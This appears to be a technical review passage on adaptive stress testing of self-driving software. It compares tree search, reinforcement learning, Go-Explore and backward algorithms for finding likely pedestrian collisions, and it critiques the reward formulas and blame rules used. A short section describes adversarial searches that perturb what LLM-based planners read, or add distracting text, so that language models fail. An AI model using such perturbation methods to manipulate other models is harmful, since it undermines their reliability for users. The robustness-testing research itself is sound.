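*M* = √(*z*₁² + *z*₂² + … + *z*₆²)

and each *z* is one of the six values divided by its standard deviation. If four of the values are one standard deviation from the mean and the other two are zero, *M* is 2 and the reward is −log 3, or −1.10. If all six values are zero, *M* and the reward are both 0. Koren and colleagues use *M* as a proxy for the probability of the disturbance.

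### The two searches and their results

Tree search chooses one seed per step, as in the aircraft tests. In DRL, a neural network takes the pedestrian's position and velocity relative to the car and outputs the mean of a normal distribution. The algorithm draws the disturbance from that distribution. After every 4,000 simulated steps, it adjusts the network so that disturbances with better returns become more probable.

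Tree search needs only the seeds, but the network needs the simulator's internal state. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, a 2019 follow-up, calls this requirement an undesirable departure from black-box testing. The training also used a discount factor of 0.99, so a disturbance in the last of 100 steps counted 37% as much as one in the first. Lee and colleagues had avoided discounting for this reason.

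Both algorithms found a collision in every set-up. A simulator call in the table is one time step.

| Set-up | Tree search: calls | Tree search: reward | Tree search: reward without noise | DRL: calls | DRL: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 491 million | −131 | −71 | 800,000 | −62 |
| 2 | 1.85 million | −38 | −15 | 800,000 | −1.7 |
| 3 | 1,610 million | −161 | −104 | 1 million | −52 |

For the column without noise, the researchers recalculated the reward of the tree-search path as if all its sensor errors were zero. They don't report rerunning the simulation without the errors, so the collision might not have happened in that case.

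### How many simulator calls each search needed

DRL needed 0.16% as many calls as tree search in set-up 1, 43% in set-up 2 and 0.06% in set-up 3. Koren and colleagues write that DRL needed less than 1% as many, which is true of set-ups 1 and 3 but not of set-up 2.

Each tree-search figure is also 100 times the average number of calls a search made before a rollout first produced a collision. The researchers averaged over 100 searches, then multiplied by 100 to represent the number of calls needed for confidence in the result. They don't mention doing this for DRL. The next table gives the tree-search figures without the multiplication.

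| Set-up | Tree search: average calls per search | DRL: calls | DRL calls divided by tree-search calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.91 million | 800,000 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 18,500 | 800,000 | 43 |
| 3 | 16.1 million | 1 million | 0.06 |

DRL still needs fewer calls in set-ups 1 and 3, by factors of about 6 and 16 instead of 600 and 1,600. In set-up 2, tree search found its first collision with about one forty-third as many calls as DRL, so a tester who wants any collision in an easy scenario would do better with tree search.

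Some of this advantage comes from how the researchers counted calls. For tree search, they counted only those up to the first collision, while for DRL they counted all those used in training up to a finished solution. In set-up 2, DRL used the extra calls to reach a much better reward, −1.7 instead of −38. A fair comparison would plot each method's best reward against the number of calls and run both methods the same number of times.

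The call counts also suggest how the researchers ran the tree search. With 2,000 iterations and paths of up to 100 steps, a single search could use at most 200,000 calls, but the averages in set-ups 1 and 3 are far higher. The study also mentions that the algorithm only later commits to the disturbances that cause the collision. The researchers therefore appear to have used the 2015 procedure, which starts a new search after each commitment. A hundred such searches could use up to 20 million calls, which is consistent with the 16.1 million in set-up 3.

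### Does the reward measure likelihood?

The claim that DRL finds likelier collisions depends on the reward, and −log(1 + *M*) is not a log-probability. For a normal distribution, the log-probability falls by *M*²/2 as a disturbance moves away from its mean. The two formulas can rank paths in opposite orders, as in this comparison of two ten-step paths:

| Path | Cost under the normal distribution, *M*²/2 | Cost in the 2018 reward, log(1 + *M*) | Cost if the reward is −*M* |
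|---|---|---|---|
| One step with *M* = 4, nine with *M* = 0 | 8 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Ten steps with *M* = 1 | 5 | 6.9 | 10 |

The second path is about 20 times as likely as the first, because *e*³ is about 20, but the study's reward is much higher for the first. When *M* doubles, *M*²/2 quadruples, while log(1 + *M*) less than doubles. The reward therefore encourages the adversary to put all the disturbance into a few violent moves, even though many small ones are more likely under the normal distribution.

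The formula also penalizes small disturbances too heavily. A step with *M* = 0.1 should add a penalty of 0.005 but adds 0.095. Over 100 such steps, the total is 9.5 instead of 0.5. Koren and colleagues observe that tree search leaves small errors in the sensor noise throughout the path and that these add up to a large penalty, but part of any such penalty comes from the formula itself.

Because of this distortion, a published reward gives only a range for the true penalty. In set-up 2, DRL's 1.7 corresponds to a true penalty of at most about 10, reached if all the disturbance fell in one step. Tree search's 38 corresponds to at least about 11, reached if the disturbance was spread evenly over 100 steps. DRL's path was therefore almost certainly more likely than tree search's.

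Set-up 1 is less clear. By the same method, tree search's path has a true cost of at least 366. The true cost of DRL's path could be as low as 37, but would exceed 400 if the disturbances all fell within 35 steps. The study describes DRL's path as smoother, with less acceleration by the pedestrian, which suggests that this path was more likely, but the rewards alone don't prove it.

Later versions of the test changed the formula without correcting it. The 2019 follow-up uses −*M*, which also ranks the two paths in the table in the wrong order. AST Toolbox's *Tutorial* still gives the logarithmic formula in its text, but the program's code returns −*M*. In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, Koren and colleagues recommend a reward proportional to the log-probability, but they also list *M* for the crossing.

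A tester can easily avoid the problem by using −*M*²/2 or the log-probability. *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023), from NASA's Ames Research Center, uses the log-probability in its reward.

### Ordinary draws and the most likely path

The gap between the two algorithms may arise because a random draw is rarely close to zero in all six values at once, even though zero is the mean and most likely value of each disturbance. Each value is typically about one standard deviation from its mean, and six such deviations give an *M* of about √6, or 2.45 (the exact average is 2.35). Only about 1 draw in 3,400 has an *M* below 0.5.

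With the published aircraft settings, tree search draws about 320 random seeds at the root, and the smallest *M* among them is typically about 0.7. At a node with only a few seeds, the adversary is limited to an *M* near 2.35.

The following estimates assume that every disturbance in a path of 100 steps is an ordinary draw from the disturbance model. They follow from the normal distribution and are not in the study.

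| Reward | Values per step | Average *M* | Expected reward over 100 steps | Tree search's reported reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up 1 | 6 | 2.35 | −119 | −131 |
| Set-up 1, without noise | 2 | 1.25 | −77 | −71 |
| Set-up 3 | 12 | 3.39 | −147 | −161 |
| Set-up 3, without noise | 4 | 1.88 | −103 | −104 |

The estimates are all within about 10% of the reported rewards, so the disturbances in the tree-search paths look about as large as random ones. The search must still have selected their direction. With steps of 0.1 seconds, as in the later simulator, random accelerations would change the pedestrian's crossing speed by only about 0.1 metres per second over 100 steps, but in the tree-search path for set-up 1 she comes almost to a stop. A seed can produce accelerations in a useful direction while its *M* stays near the average.

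This explanation depends on the length of the paths, which the study doesn't report. If the path in set-up 1 had only 50 steps, *M* would have to be about 13 in a typical step to reach −131, and the disturbances would be far from ordinary. In set-up 2, the reward of −38 fits about 32 steps of ordinary draws. At 0.1 seconds per step, that is about the time the car needs to reach the crossing. But 32 ordinary steps without noise would give −25, and the reported figure is −15, so in this set-up the search probably did find calmer movements than random draws would produce.

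A neural network avoids this limitation because it can learn to return a mean of zero for the sensor errors and to shrink the spread of its draws until almost no noise remains. The reward of −1.7 in set-up 2 shows that a path can be almost undisturbed.

This is a real advantage of DRL for the stated goal of finding the single most likely path, but it matters less to a developer. Sensors are never free of noise for a whole approach, and an ordinary crossing that ends safely would also have a reward of about −119 over 100 steps, before the penalty for not finding a collision. The tree-search path's poor reward in set-up 1 therefore doesn't mean that its sensor noise was unusual. The pedestrian's movements are more informative. Excluding noise, the difference in set-up 1 shrinks to −71 for tree search against −62 for DRL, though DRL keeps a clear lead in the other two set-ups.

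Another way to avoid the problem is to sample from all failing paths in proportion to their probability, so that the results contain a realistic amount of noise. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) trains a generative model to do this and reports tests on problems with up to 1,200 values.

### The comparison a year later

The 2019 follow-up ran both algorithms again at the same crossing, from 32 initial states with different positions and speeds. The paths had at most 50 steps, and the reward per step was −*M*.

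| Result | Tree search | DRL with the same type of network |
|---|---|---|
| Initial states with a collision | 21 of 32 | 29 of 32 |
| Average reward of the collisions | −193 | −230 |
| Best reward | −146 | −139 |

DRL found collisions from more initial states, including the best one. But tree search's collisions were better on average, which doesn't fit the claim that DRL generally finds likelier failures. The averages cover different initial states, though, and DRL's additional collisions would have lowered its average if they came from states where a collision is hard to cause. Comparing only the states where both methods found collisions would test this explanation.

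These figures also show that ordinary draws can't fully explain the results. Fifty steps with an average *M* of 2.35 would total about 118, much less than the 193 for tree search. Some initial states may have required larger disturbances, or the seeds may have produced disturbances from a wider distribution than the one in the reward.

Koren's doctoral thesis, *Approximate methods for validating autonomous systems in simulation* (2021), nevertheless states that DRL performs better than tree search on problems with continuous states. The crossing results support this for coverage and for the best reward, but not for every measure. Tree search has also remained in use for driving, and *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (2026) uses a multi-objective version to generate dangerous traffic scenarios. Since the crossing test, researchers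 have applied both algorithms to longer and harder driving scenarios.

### Two pedestrians controlled by one seed

In set-up 3, the car hits the second pedestrian, who starts 5 metres away, and never touches the first. The ideal adversary would disturb the first pedestrian's walk only where that helps cause the collision.

DRL comes close to this. The first pedestrian turns slightly to the right at the start, which leaves the second one closer to the car. The first then holds a steady course with very little acceleration. In the tree-search path, the same pedestrian walks on for a while and then accelerates hard towards the far side of the road. Koren and colleagues attribute this to the seeds, since a single seed sets all 12 values in a step.

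The rewards fit this explanation. From set-up 1 to set-up 3, DRL's reward improves from −62 to −52, which could happen if the additional pedestrian made a collision easier to cause. Tree search's reward falls by 30, from −131 to −161. Ordinary random draws for a second pedestrian would lower it by about 28, which suggests that the search had almost no success in reducing the penalty from the uninvolved pedestrian.

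A tester can remove the coupling by letting the adversary set the values directly, if the simulator allows it. AdaStress, a later software package for AST, samples the random variables itself when the simulator exposes them and otherwise sets a seed.

### Which collisions were the car's fault

Koren and colleagues blame the pedestrian for the collisions in set-ups 1 and 3, because she moves towards the car. They say these cases give a designer no insight into how to improve the car.

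The researchers blame the car only in set-up 2. The pedestrian simply walks across, but the car doesn't look for people approaching the crossing, so it reacts only when she is already in the road and it has very little time. They propose extending the car's sensing beyond the kerb. This is sensible, although they had built the weakness into the car themselves. The result is evidence that AST can exploit a known flaw in driving software, which is a weaker result than finding an unknown one.

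The only collision that called for a repair was also the easiest to find. Tree search took an average of 18,500 calls to find it, compared with millions for each of the other two, so most of the computation went into collisions from which the designer learned nothing. This happened because the researchers had defined failure as any collision. They recommend counting only collisions for which the car is responsible, which requires a formal definition of blame. In this study they assigned blame by their own judgement, and later researchers tried several ways of building it into the search.

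## Adapting the search to long scenarios, many road users and slow simulators

In the hardest set-up of the first driving test, tree search used an average of 16.1 million simulator calls to find a collision. This was practical only because the simulator was simple. If each call took 0.05 seconds, the search would last more than nine days. At that speed, even 2,000 runs of 100 steps would take about 2.8 hours for one initial state, and 100 initial states would take one machine about eleven and a half days.

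### Long paths without a miss distance

Long paths are especially hard to search when the simulator cannot provide a miss distance, because the adversary gets no sign of progress until it happens to cause a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (2020) applied Go-Explore to this problem. The algorithm had set records on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player must complete several tasks before scoring.

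Go-Explore keeps a pool of points it has already reached, called cells. Each run picks a cell, returns to it by repeating the disturbances that led there, continues with random disturbances, and adds any new cells to the pool. The algorithm picks cells at random, but favours those with high estimated returns and those it has seldom visited. Tree search also returns to earlier points, but its selection starts from the root each time and rarely gets beyond the first few steps. Go-Explore can pick a cell at step 60 and explore from there.

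The researchers defined a cell by the time step and the rounded disturbance at that step, so that the search could still treat the simulator as a black box. All paths with a similar disturbance at step 30 share a cell, even if the pedestrian is at the kerb in one and in the middle of the road in another. This keeps the pool small, but the algorithm stores only the best-scoring path to each cell, so it may discard one that was closer to a collision.

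The researchers compared three search algorithms on three versions of the pedestrian crossing, with 100 iterations for each.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian's distance from the centre of the lane | 4 metres | 6 metres | 6 metres |
| Steps | 50 of 0.1 seconds | 50 of 0.1 seconds | 100 of 0.05 seconds |
| Miss distance in the reward | Yes | No | No |
| Deep reinforcement learning (DRL) | Collision | None | None |
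| Tree search | Collision | Collision | None |
| Go-Explore | Collision | Collision | Collision |

The hard version covers the same five seconds as the medium one in twice as many steps. This makes the tree larger, and the random accelerations in a rollout cancel out more over the shorter steps. The typical change in the pedestrian's speed falls by a factor of √2, or about 30%, so a rollout is less likely to bring her in front of the car.

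Go-Explore was the only method that found a collision on the hard version. But on the easy version, DRL found the most likely collision of the three methods and Go-Explore the least likely, and on the medium version, tree search found a more likely collision than Go-Explore. A tester who has a miss distance, as one usually does at a crossing, therefore has little reason to choose Go-Explore. The iteration budget was also small, so tree search might have found a collision on the hard version if it had run longer.

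### Working backwards from a known failure

On the easy version, tree search and Go-Explore improved little after finding their first collision. The researchers then used the backward algorithm to find more likely versions of these collisions. It trains a neural network from a known failing path, starting at the end of the path and working backward.

Suppose a 50-step path ends in a collision. The first training runs start just before the end, so the network only has to learn the last disturbance. Once it can do this, the starting point moves back one step. The network can already cause a collision from the following step, so it has only one more disturbance to learn. When the starting point reaches the initial state, the network can produce the whole path. Its disturbances are partly random during training, so it can depart from the original path and keep any changes that raise the return.

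The backward algorithm improved every collision in the study. On the easy version, where the car hits a pedestrian who does nothing unusual, it brought both tree search and DRL close to the best possible reward. Tree search can't refine a good disturbance when it uses seeds, so a tester can use it to find a collision and then use the backward algorithm to make that collision more likely. Some of the improvement may be due to extra computation, because the backward algorithm ran for another 100 iterations with batches ten times as large.

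### From a cheap simulator to a detailed one

The known failure can also come from a different simulator. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) used DRL to find a failure in a fast simulator, then used the backward algorithm to reproduce it in a more detailed one. The same disturbances may not cause a collision in both. For example, if the car brakes slightly earlier in the detailed simulator, it may just miss the pedestrian. A small change in her motion may restore the collision, and the backward algorithm searches for such changes.

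In this version, training starts 10 steps before the end and moves back 4 steps whenever a batch of runs includes a failure. If the network finds no failure within a set number of batches, the starting point moves back anyway, which leaves more time to change the outcome. After five moves in a row without a failure, the algorithm rejects the original failure as spurious, that is, caused by the faster simulator's inaccuracy.

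The researchers tested the method on four pairs of simulators, all with a car and a pedestrian at a crossing. The table shows how many steps each method simulated before it found a collision. In the last column, the backward algorithm starts with the network already trained in the faster simulator.

| Simplification in the cheap simulator | Cheap steps | Detailed steps, DRL alone | Detailed steps, new network | Detailed steps, reused network |
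|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps of 0.5 instead of 0.1 seconds | 25,600 | 44,800 | 19,760 | 15,230 |
| State rounded to one decimal place | 57,200 | 46,800 | 13,320 | 2,840 |
| No tracker to smooth the measurements | 112,000 | 44,800 | 18,600 | 2,750 |
| No simulated lidar | 100,000 | 135,000 | 6,330 | Not possible |

With a new network, the backward algorithm needed 5% to 44% as many detailed steps as DRL alone, and the collisions it found had better rewards in all four cases. Reusing the network reduced the number of steps further, but Koren and colleagues mention other trials where a reused network found nothing and a new one succeeded. They suspect the reused network's disturbances had become too uniform to explore. In the lidar test, they could not reuse the network because the two simulators had different numbers of disturbances.

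Whether the method saves time depends on how much faster the simple simulator is than the detailed one. In the tracker test with a new network, 112,000 simple steps saved 26,200 detailed ones, so a detailed step would have to take more than 4.3 times as long as a simple one. In the lidar test, 100,000 simple steps saved almost 129,000 detailed ones, so the method would save time even if both simulators ran at the same speed. The savings are smaller if the simulator cannot start in the middle of a path, because it then has to replay the earlier steps before every training run.

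The researchers also tried DriveSim, Nvidia's detailed driving simulator. After 265,450 steps in the faster simulator, they needed 4,060 steps in DriveSim to find a collision. The DriveSim steps took 10 hours, or almost nine seconds each. At that speed, a tree search with 2,000 runs of 100 steps would take about 20 days for one initial state. The car still used the simple driving formula from the first test, so the result is evidence that the method can run on an industrial simulator, but not that it can find faults in industrial driving software.

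The method searches near a failure found in the simpler simulator, so it may miss failures that exist only in the detailed one. Koren and colleagues accept this because they want one likely and instructive failure, not the total probability of failure. Their claim that spurious failures take little computation to reject is less well supported, since all five tests started from a failure that had a counterpart in the detailed simulator.

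### Exact replay and saved states

Go-Explore and tree search with seeds both return to earlier points by replay. If small timing differences alter one step in 100, a tree node at step 4 still represents the intended situation 96% of the time, but a Go-Explore cell at step 80 does so only 45% of the time. Inexact replay therefore harms methods that go deeper more.

When a node mixes different situations in this way, the search may abandon a promising branch or keep returning to one where a collision happened once by chance. The algorithm can also report that collision as its result, because it stores the best path it has found.

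Saving the simulator's complete state solves part of this problem. All runs from a state saved at step 80 begin in the same situation, so only the later steps can vary. The tester can repeat those steps to see how often the collision recurs. The saved state has to include the driving software's memory and any messages in transit between its parts. Saving such a state was impossible with the compiled ACAS X program and may be difficult with commercial driving software.

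Reusing saved simulator states also reduces computing time, though not by much in a shallow tree. The savings are larger if the search commits to its early disturbances. Lytskjold and Mengshoel used such a search to test an autonomous ferry in *Speeding up Adaptive Stress Testing* (2023). After a set number of runs, their algorithm makes the root's most-visited child the new root, discards the other branches and saves the simulator's state there. Later runs start from that state.

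With a detailed ferry simulator and paths of 25 steps, 440 runs took 227 seconds, or 55% of the 413 seconds that ordinary tree search with seeds took. The root moved down as far as step 22. If the runs were spread evenly over these depths, the average run would compute 14 of the 25 steps, or 56%, close to the measured 55%.

Committing prevents the search from undoing a bad early choice. Lytskjold and Mengshoel partly make up for this by building many trees.

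### Neural networks that guide the tree

Lytskjold and Mengshoel also added two neural networks, an idea from the game-playing program AlphaZero. The rollout network replaces random rollout choices with seeds that earlier trees often used in similar situations. The value network predicts the return of a seed, and the algorithm adds this prediction to the seed's selection score. Both networks need the vessels' positions and headings as input, so the simulator is no longer a complete black box.

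The researchers ran 200 searches with each version on a much simpler simulator, with 9,000 runs per search.

| Version | Searches that found a collision |
|---|---|
| Ordinary tree search with seeds | 71 |
| Committing to early steps | 59 |
| Committing, with value network | 41 |
| Committing, with rollout network | 74 |
| Committing, with both networks | 78 |

The difference between 78 and 71 is small enough to be due to chance. Committing without any network seems to have made the search worse, and adding only the value network made it worse still. The rollout network appears to make up for the loss from committing, which makes sense because rollouts determine most of a path when the tree is shallow.

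Lytskjold and Mengshoel estimate that their full method could double the rate at which a search finds failures. They base this on 10% more failures in the simple simulator and 45% less time per run in the detailed one, but did not measure the two gains together. Most of the estimated gain comes from saved states, and the 10% may be chance. Because the networks also take time to run, the researchers estimate that using both networks and saved states is best only when a simulated run takes more than about 0.2 seconds.

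*Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment* (Moss, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) proposed learned rollouts for cars, using a network trained in advance with deep reinforcement learning. The network doesn't need the positions of all the vehicles. Its input can be just the distance to a failure, which adaptive stress testing already requires, or the rate at which that distance is shrinking. The simulator can therefore remain a black box, but the network cannot distinguish a pedestrian 10 metres ahead of the car from one 10 metres to its side.

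Moss and colleagues also change the reward so that the adversary earns something at every step in which the vehicles come closer. They argue that this speeds up the search without changing which path is best, but the best path can still change. The extra rewards add up to the initial distance minus the final one, and the final distance can differ between collisions because they measure it between the vehicles' centres. If one collision ends at 2 metres and another at 4, the first gains two extra points and can rank higher even if it is up to seven times less likely, since *e*² is about 7.4. Setting the final distance to zero for every collision would remove this bias.

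### Many road users

A simple fix is to give each road user a separate seed, so that one seed no longer sets everyone's move. If a collision requires a 1-in-10 move from each of three drivers in the same step, the adversary can then find those moves in about 30 tries instead of 1,000, provided that each move on its own brings the car closer to a collision. If only the combination has any effect, separate seeds don't help.

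Separate choices also make the tree deeper. If the algorithm decides for ten vehicles one after another, each time step takes up ten levels, so a tree that reaches only three or four levels would not cover even one step.

DRL avoids this because the network sets all the values for a step at once. It can still leave an uninvolved road user almost undisturbed, as it did in the first driving test.

Koren and colleagues say that AST can find failures without simplifying the scenario, even though autonomous systems interact with many others. Their driving example has only one pedestrian, so it is weak evidence that AST would work at a busy junction. More road users also make it harder for the network to learn whose move caused a collision.

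### One network for many initial states

Running a separate search for each initial state soon takes too much computation. In *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, five numbers describe the initial state of the crossing: two for the pedestrian's position, one for the car's position and one for the speed of each. Trying two values for each number gives 2⁵ = 32 initial states, and trying three gives 3⁵ = 243.

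The researchers instead trained one network for the whole range. Each training run starts from a random initial state, which the network receives as input along with its own previous disturbance. The network is recurrent, so it carries a memory from one step to the next, which lets it work without the simulator's internal state. The researchers expected nearby initial states to need similar disturbances, so learning from one would help with others.

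The table compares this network with the earlier tree-search results and with separate recurrent networks for the same 32 initial states. The averages include only the states from which a method found a collision.

| Method | Initial states with a collision | Average reward | Best reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, one search per state | 21 | −193 | −146 |
| DRL, one recurrent network per state | 30 | −236 | −126 |
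| DRL, one network for all states | 25 | −148 | −99 |

The single network found the most likely collision, but it failed to find a collision from five more initial states than the separate networks did. Its average may be better partly because the states it missed were difficult ones. When the researchers let it start anywhere in the regions around the 32 states, it found a collision in every region and its best reward rose to −92. This test was easier, because the other methods could start only from the centre of each region, but it shows that a coarse grid can miss the most likely failure.

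It is less clear how many simulation steps the single network needs for training. It settled on a solution after about 100 iterations. The study describes each iteration as 1,000 runs of at most 50 steps, which gives at most five million steps in total, but it also states a batch size of 500,000 steps, which gives 50 million. Tree search with 2,000 runs of 50 steps per initial state would use 3.2 million steps for 32 initial states and 24.3 million for 243. By the lower estimate, the network uses fewer steps than tree search on the 243-state grid, but by the higher one it does so only once the grid has four values per number, or 1,024 initial states.

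A tester who knows how often each initial state occurs in traffic could also add that state's log-probability to the return, so that rare initial states would yield lower returns than common ones, other things being equal.

### Errors in perception

The searches described so far disturb a pedestrian's movement or add errors to her measured position. Testing the perception software requires disturbing the raw sensor data. Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022) did this in *How Do We Fail?* with lidar, which measures distances with laser beams and returns a cloud of points. They added simulated rain to 123 scenes recorded in clear weather. The rain removes some points, shifts others and creates false ones where a beam hits a drop.

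Seeds work well here because one scan contains far too many points for an adversary to set individually, but a single seed fixes the effect of the rain on all of them. Tree search chose the seeds, with up to 2,000 iterations per scene. Failures were tracking or prediction errors rather than collisions. The software failed if it lost track of another vehicle, misplaced it by more than 2 metres, or if its five most confident predictions of the vehicle's future position were all wrong by more than 15 metres.

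| Rain and type of failure | Random search | Tree search |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain, tracking or prediction | 25.1% of scenes | 51.2% of scenes |
| Light rain, tracking or prediction | 22.1% | 31.7% |
| Light rain, prediction only | 21.9% | 29.3% |

Tree search clearly outperformed random search in heavy rain, finding failures in 63 scenes compared with 31. The evidence is weaker in light rain, where tree search led by 12 scenes under the broader definition of failure and by 9 for prediction failures alone. Both methods used the same number of iterations, but tree search took 90 minutes per scene and random search took 60, so equal computing time would have narrowed the gap. Running tree search on all 123 scenes takes almost eight days on one machine.

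Delecki and colleagues also tried an adversarial attack that uses the object detector's internal features to find and remove the most important points. The attack found failures in 69.1% of the scenes, more than tree search did, but it removed about 8% of the points on the affected vehicle, compared with 0.04% for tree search in heavy rain. Rain is unlikely to remove points from a vehicle so selectively.

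In a simpler test on one vehicle, each lidar point had a 10% chance of disappearing. Tree search caused a failure by removing 15 points in a single scan, after which the software estimated that the vehicle was facing almost the opposite way. The attack removed 112 points over several scans. Each missing point makes a path nine times less likely (0.1 versus 0.9), so the failure found by tree search is far more likely than the one found by the attack.

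In one failure in rain, the software predicted that a car in the next lane would turn across the automated car's path, but that car was driving straight ahead. Delecki and colleagues suggest that the automated car might then brake hard for no reason. The recorded scenes cannot confirm this because they play out the same way whatever the driving software does. To learn whether a perception failure leads to a crash, a tester needs a simulator in which the automated car can react.

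Simulating every sensor inside such a search would be slow. Moss and colleagues therefore first run the simulator with its sensors and perception software, and record the difference between the true and perceived positions and speeds. They then train a neural network to estimate how likely each error is in a given situation. The network can learn, for instance, that errors are larger for distant vehicles. The tree search draws its disturbances from this network, so it doesn't have to produce images. The researchers can add situations reached during the search to the training data and repeat both stages.

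The model is learned from simulated sensors, so it can only be as accurate as they are. It also depends only on the current situation, so it does not represent errors that carry over from the previous measurement.

### Planners that use language models

Some researchers now use large language models to choose a vehicle's manoeuvres from a written description of the traffic. In *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues (2025) apply tree search to these descriptions. They freeze a highway simulation at one moment and let the adversary change the description the model reads. The adversary can remove information about position, speed, acceleration or lane, add noise, shuffle the details, remove worked examples, or set a cautious or aggressive driving style.

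There are 15 combinations of sensor information if at least one type must remain. Two driving styles and three further yes-or-no choices bring the total to 15 × 2 × 8 = 240 versions of the description. The researchers ask the model for five decisions per version, so a complete test of 20 traffic situations requires 24,000 answers and can cost more than $100. They use tree search to avoid trying every version.

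The reward at each step is the increase in a score for undesirable behaviour. One score is entropy, which measures how much the five decisions differ. It is 0 if all five are "accelerate" and 0.42 if three are "accelerate" and two are "merge left", on a scale where five different decisions score 1. Entropy indicates hesitation but not necessarily danger, since different decisions may all be safe and identical ones may all cause a crash. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore also offer a score based on the outcome of the decisions in the simulator.

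Language models can answer the same question differently each time, which would normally prevent exact replay. The researchers solve this by storing the five answers for each version and reusing them whenever the search returns to it. This keeps the tree consistent, but five answers are a small sample. If a model makes a dangerous decision 10% of the time, all five stored answers will be safe in 59% of cases, and the search will miss the danger because it never queries the model about that version again.

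Unlike AST as Lee and colleagues defined it, this test doesn't include likelihood in the reward, so losing one sensor counts the same as losing another. Chakraborty and colleagues say a tester could add a penalty for unlikely faults. The test also searches one moment at a time rather than a whole drive, which avoids the problem of long paths. The driving trees use three small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and larger models may respond differently.

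A language model can also take the adversary's place. In *Exploring Critical Testing Scenarios for Decision-Making Policies*, Xu, Pei and colleagues (2024) argue that tree search and reinforcement learning require extra tuning and training. They give a language model an earlier scenario and its test result, and ask for a harder one. For some scenarios they make small random changes instead, because language models are poor at fine adjustments and tend to propose a round number such as 50 where 51.7 is needed. They select scenarios for danger and variety, not likelihood, so their method does not replace a search for the most likely failure.

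Other recent work uses tree search to test language models. *Adaptive Distraction* (NeurIPS 2025) uses it to add distracting text to questions without changing the correct answer, and reports that performance fell by more than 45% on average. *ProbeLLM* (2026) runs two search trees, one that looks for new kinds of failure and one that explores around failures already found. Before each test, it chooses which tree to extend. A similar division could help in driving tests, where AST tends to settle on one failure and spend the remaining runs refining it.

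## Adapting the goal: avoidable, varied and realistic collisions

A faster search is of little use if the collisions it finds don't help a developer improve the car. In the first driving test, Koren and colleagues blamed the pedestrian for two of their three collisions. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) reports the same pattern in a busier scene with two cars and two pedestrians. Tree search found 25 failures, and in all of them a pedestrian walked up to the leading car after it had stopped well before the crossing.

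The original reward makes both the blameless collisions and the repetition likely. It ignores who caused a collision, and a pedestrian can reach a stationary car by walking a few more steps. A working car may hit her only after a rare combination of movements and sensor errors. Once the tree contains a collision with a stationary car, small variations of it score almost as well. The reward does not favor a different kind of failure, so the selection rule keeps returning to that branch.

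### Rules of responsible driving

Corso and colleagues dealt with the blameless collisions by changing what counted as a failure. They used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical driving rules published in 2017 that would prevent all collisions if everyone on the road followed them. Under RSS, a person or car is responsible for a collision if they did not respond properly once the situation became dangerous.

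A situation is dangerous when two road users are too close both along the road and across it. For a car at speed *v*₁ behind someone moving in the same direction at speed *v*₂, the minimum safe distance along the road is

*d* = *v*₁ρ + *a*ρ²/2 + (*v*₁ + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*) − *v*₂²/(2*B*)

or zero if the result is negative. Here ρ is the response time, *a* is the greatest acceleration allowed during it, *b* is the least braking the car must then apply, and *B* is the hardest braking possible for the road user in front. The first two terms give the distance the car covers before it reacts, the third gives its braking distance, and the fourth gives the braking distance of the road user in front.

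Corso and colleagues set ρ to zero and both braking values to 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity, or 6.9 metres per second squared. A car approaching a crossing at 11.2 metres per second then has a minimum safe distance of 9.1 metres from a pedestrian who isn't moving along the road. A similar formula gives the minimum safe distance across the road. With their values, a pedestrian walking towards the car's path at 1.4 metres per second is too close at 2 metres.

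When both distances are too short, the proper response depends on which became too short last. If it was the distance along the road, the car must brake at 0.7 g or harder. If it was the distance across the road, the car only has to stop any sideways movement towards the pedestrian. A program can therefore label the car's behaviour at each time step as proper or improper, and *f*_imp is the share of improper steps in a path.

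A collision now counts as a failure only if *f*_imp is above a threshold that the tester chooses. The published reward has three cases:

- If the run ends in such a collision, the reward is 0.
- If time runs out first, the reward is −α − β*f*_imp, with α = 10,000 and β = 1,000.
- At every other step, the reward is −*M*, the distance of the disturbance from its mean, as in earlier driving tests.

The penalty in the second case has the wrong sign. A run in which the car behaves improperly half the time earns −10,500, while a run with no improper behavior earns −10,000, so the penalty steers the search away from improper behavior. Corso and colleagues wanted to steer the search toward it, because they expected paths with more improper steps to be closer to a collision. Replacing *f*_imp with 1 − *f*_imp would fix the formula.

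The experiment used DRL instead of tree search and sampled 1,000 paths with each reward. With the ordinary reward, the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision. With the RSS reward, every collision included some improper driving by the car, and in most the car drove improperly for more than a quarter of the time steps. The new failure event may have been enough to redirect the search despite the faulty penalty, or the program may have used the correct sign for the penalty.

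### What the blame rules misjudge

The rules assess responsibility, so a car can satisfy them without doing all it could to limit harm. Suppose a pedestrian is standing 1 metre from the car's path and steps out when the car is 8 metres away. The distance along the road was already too short, at less than 9.1 metres, so the distance across the road became too short last. In that case the rules only require the car not to move sideways towards her. Braking fully would reduce the impact speed from 40 km/h to about 14 km/h, but the rules used in this study would call the car's behaviour proper even if it didn't brake at all.

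The result also depends on the chosen response time. Corso and colleagues used zero because their simulated car reacts instantly, and they advise industrial users to choose the settings carefully. Raising the response time to one second increases the safe distance along the road from 9.1 to 22.5 metres. The safe distance from a person standing at the kerb increases from zero to about 3 metres, because she could start walking during that second. A car that passes her at full speed, 1 metre away, therefore counts as behaving properly with a response time of zero but improperly with one second.

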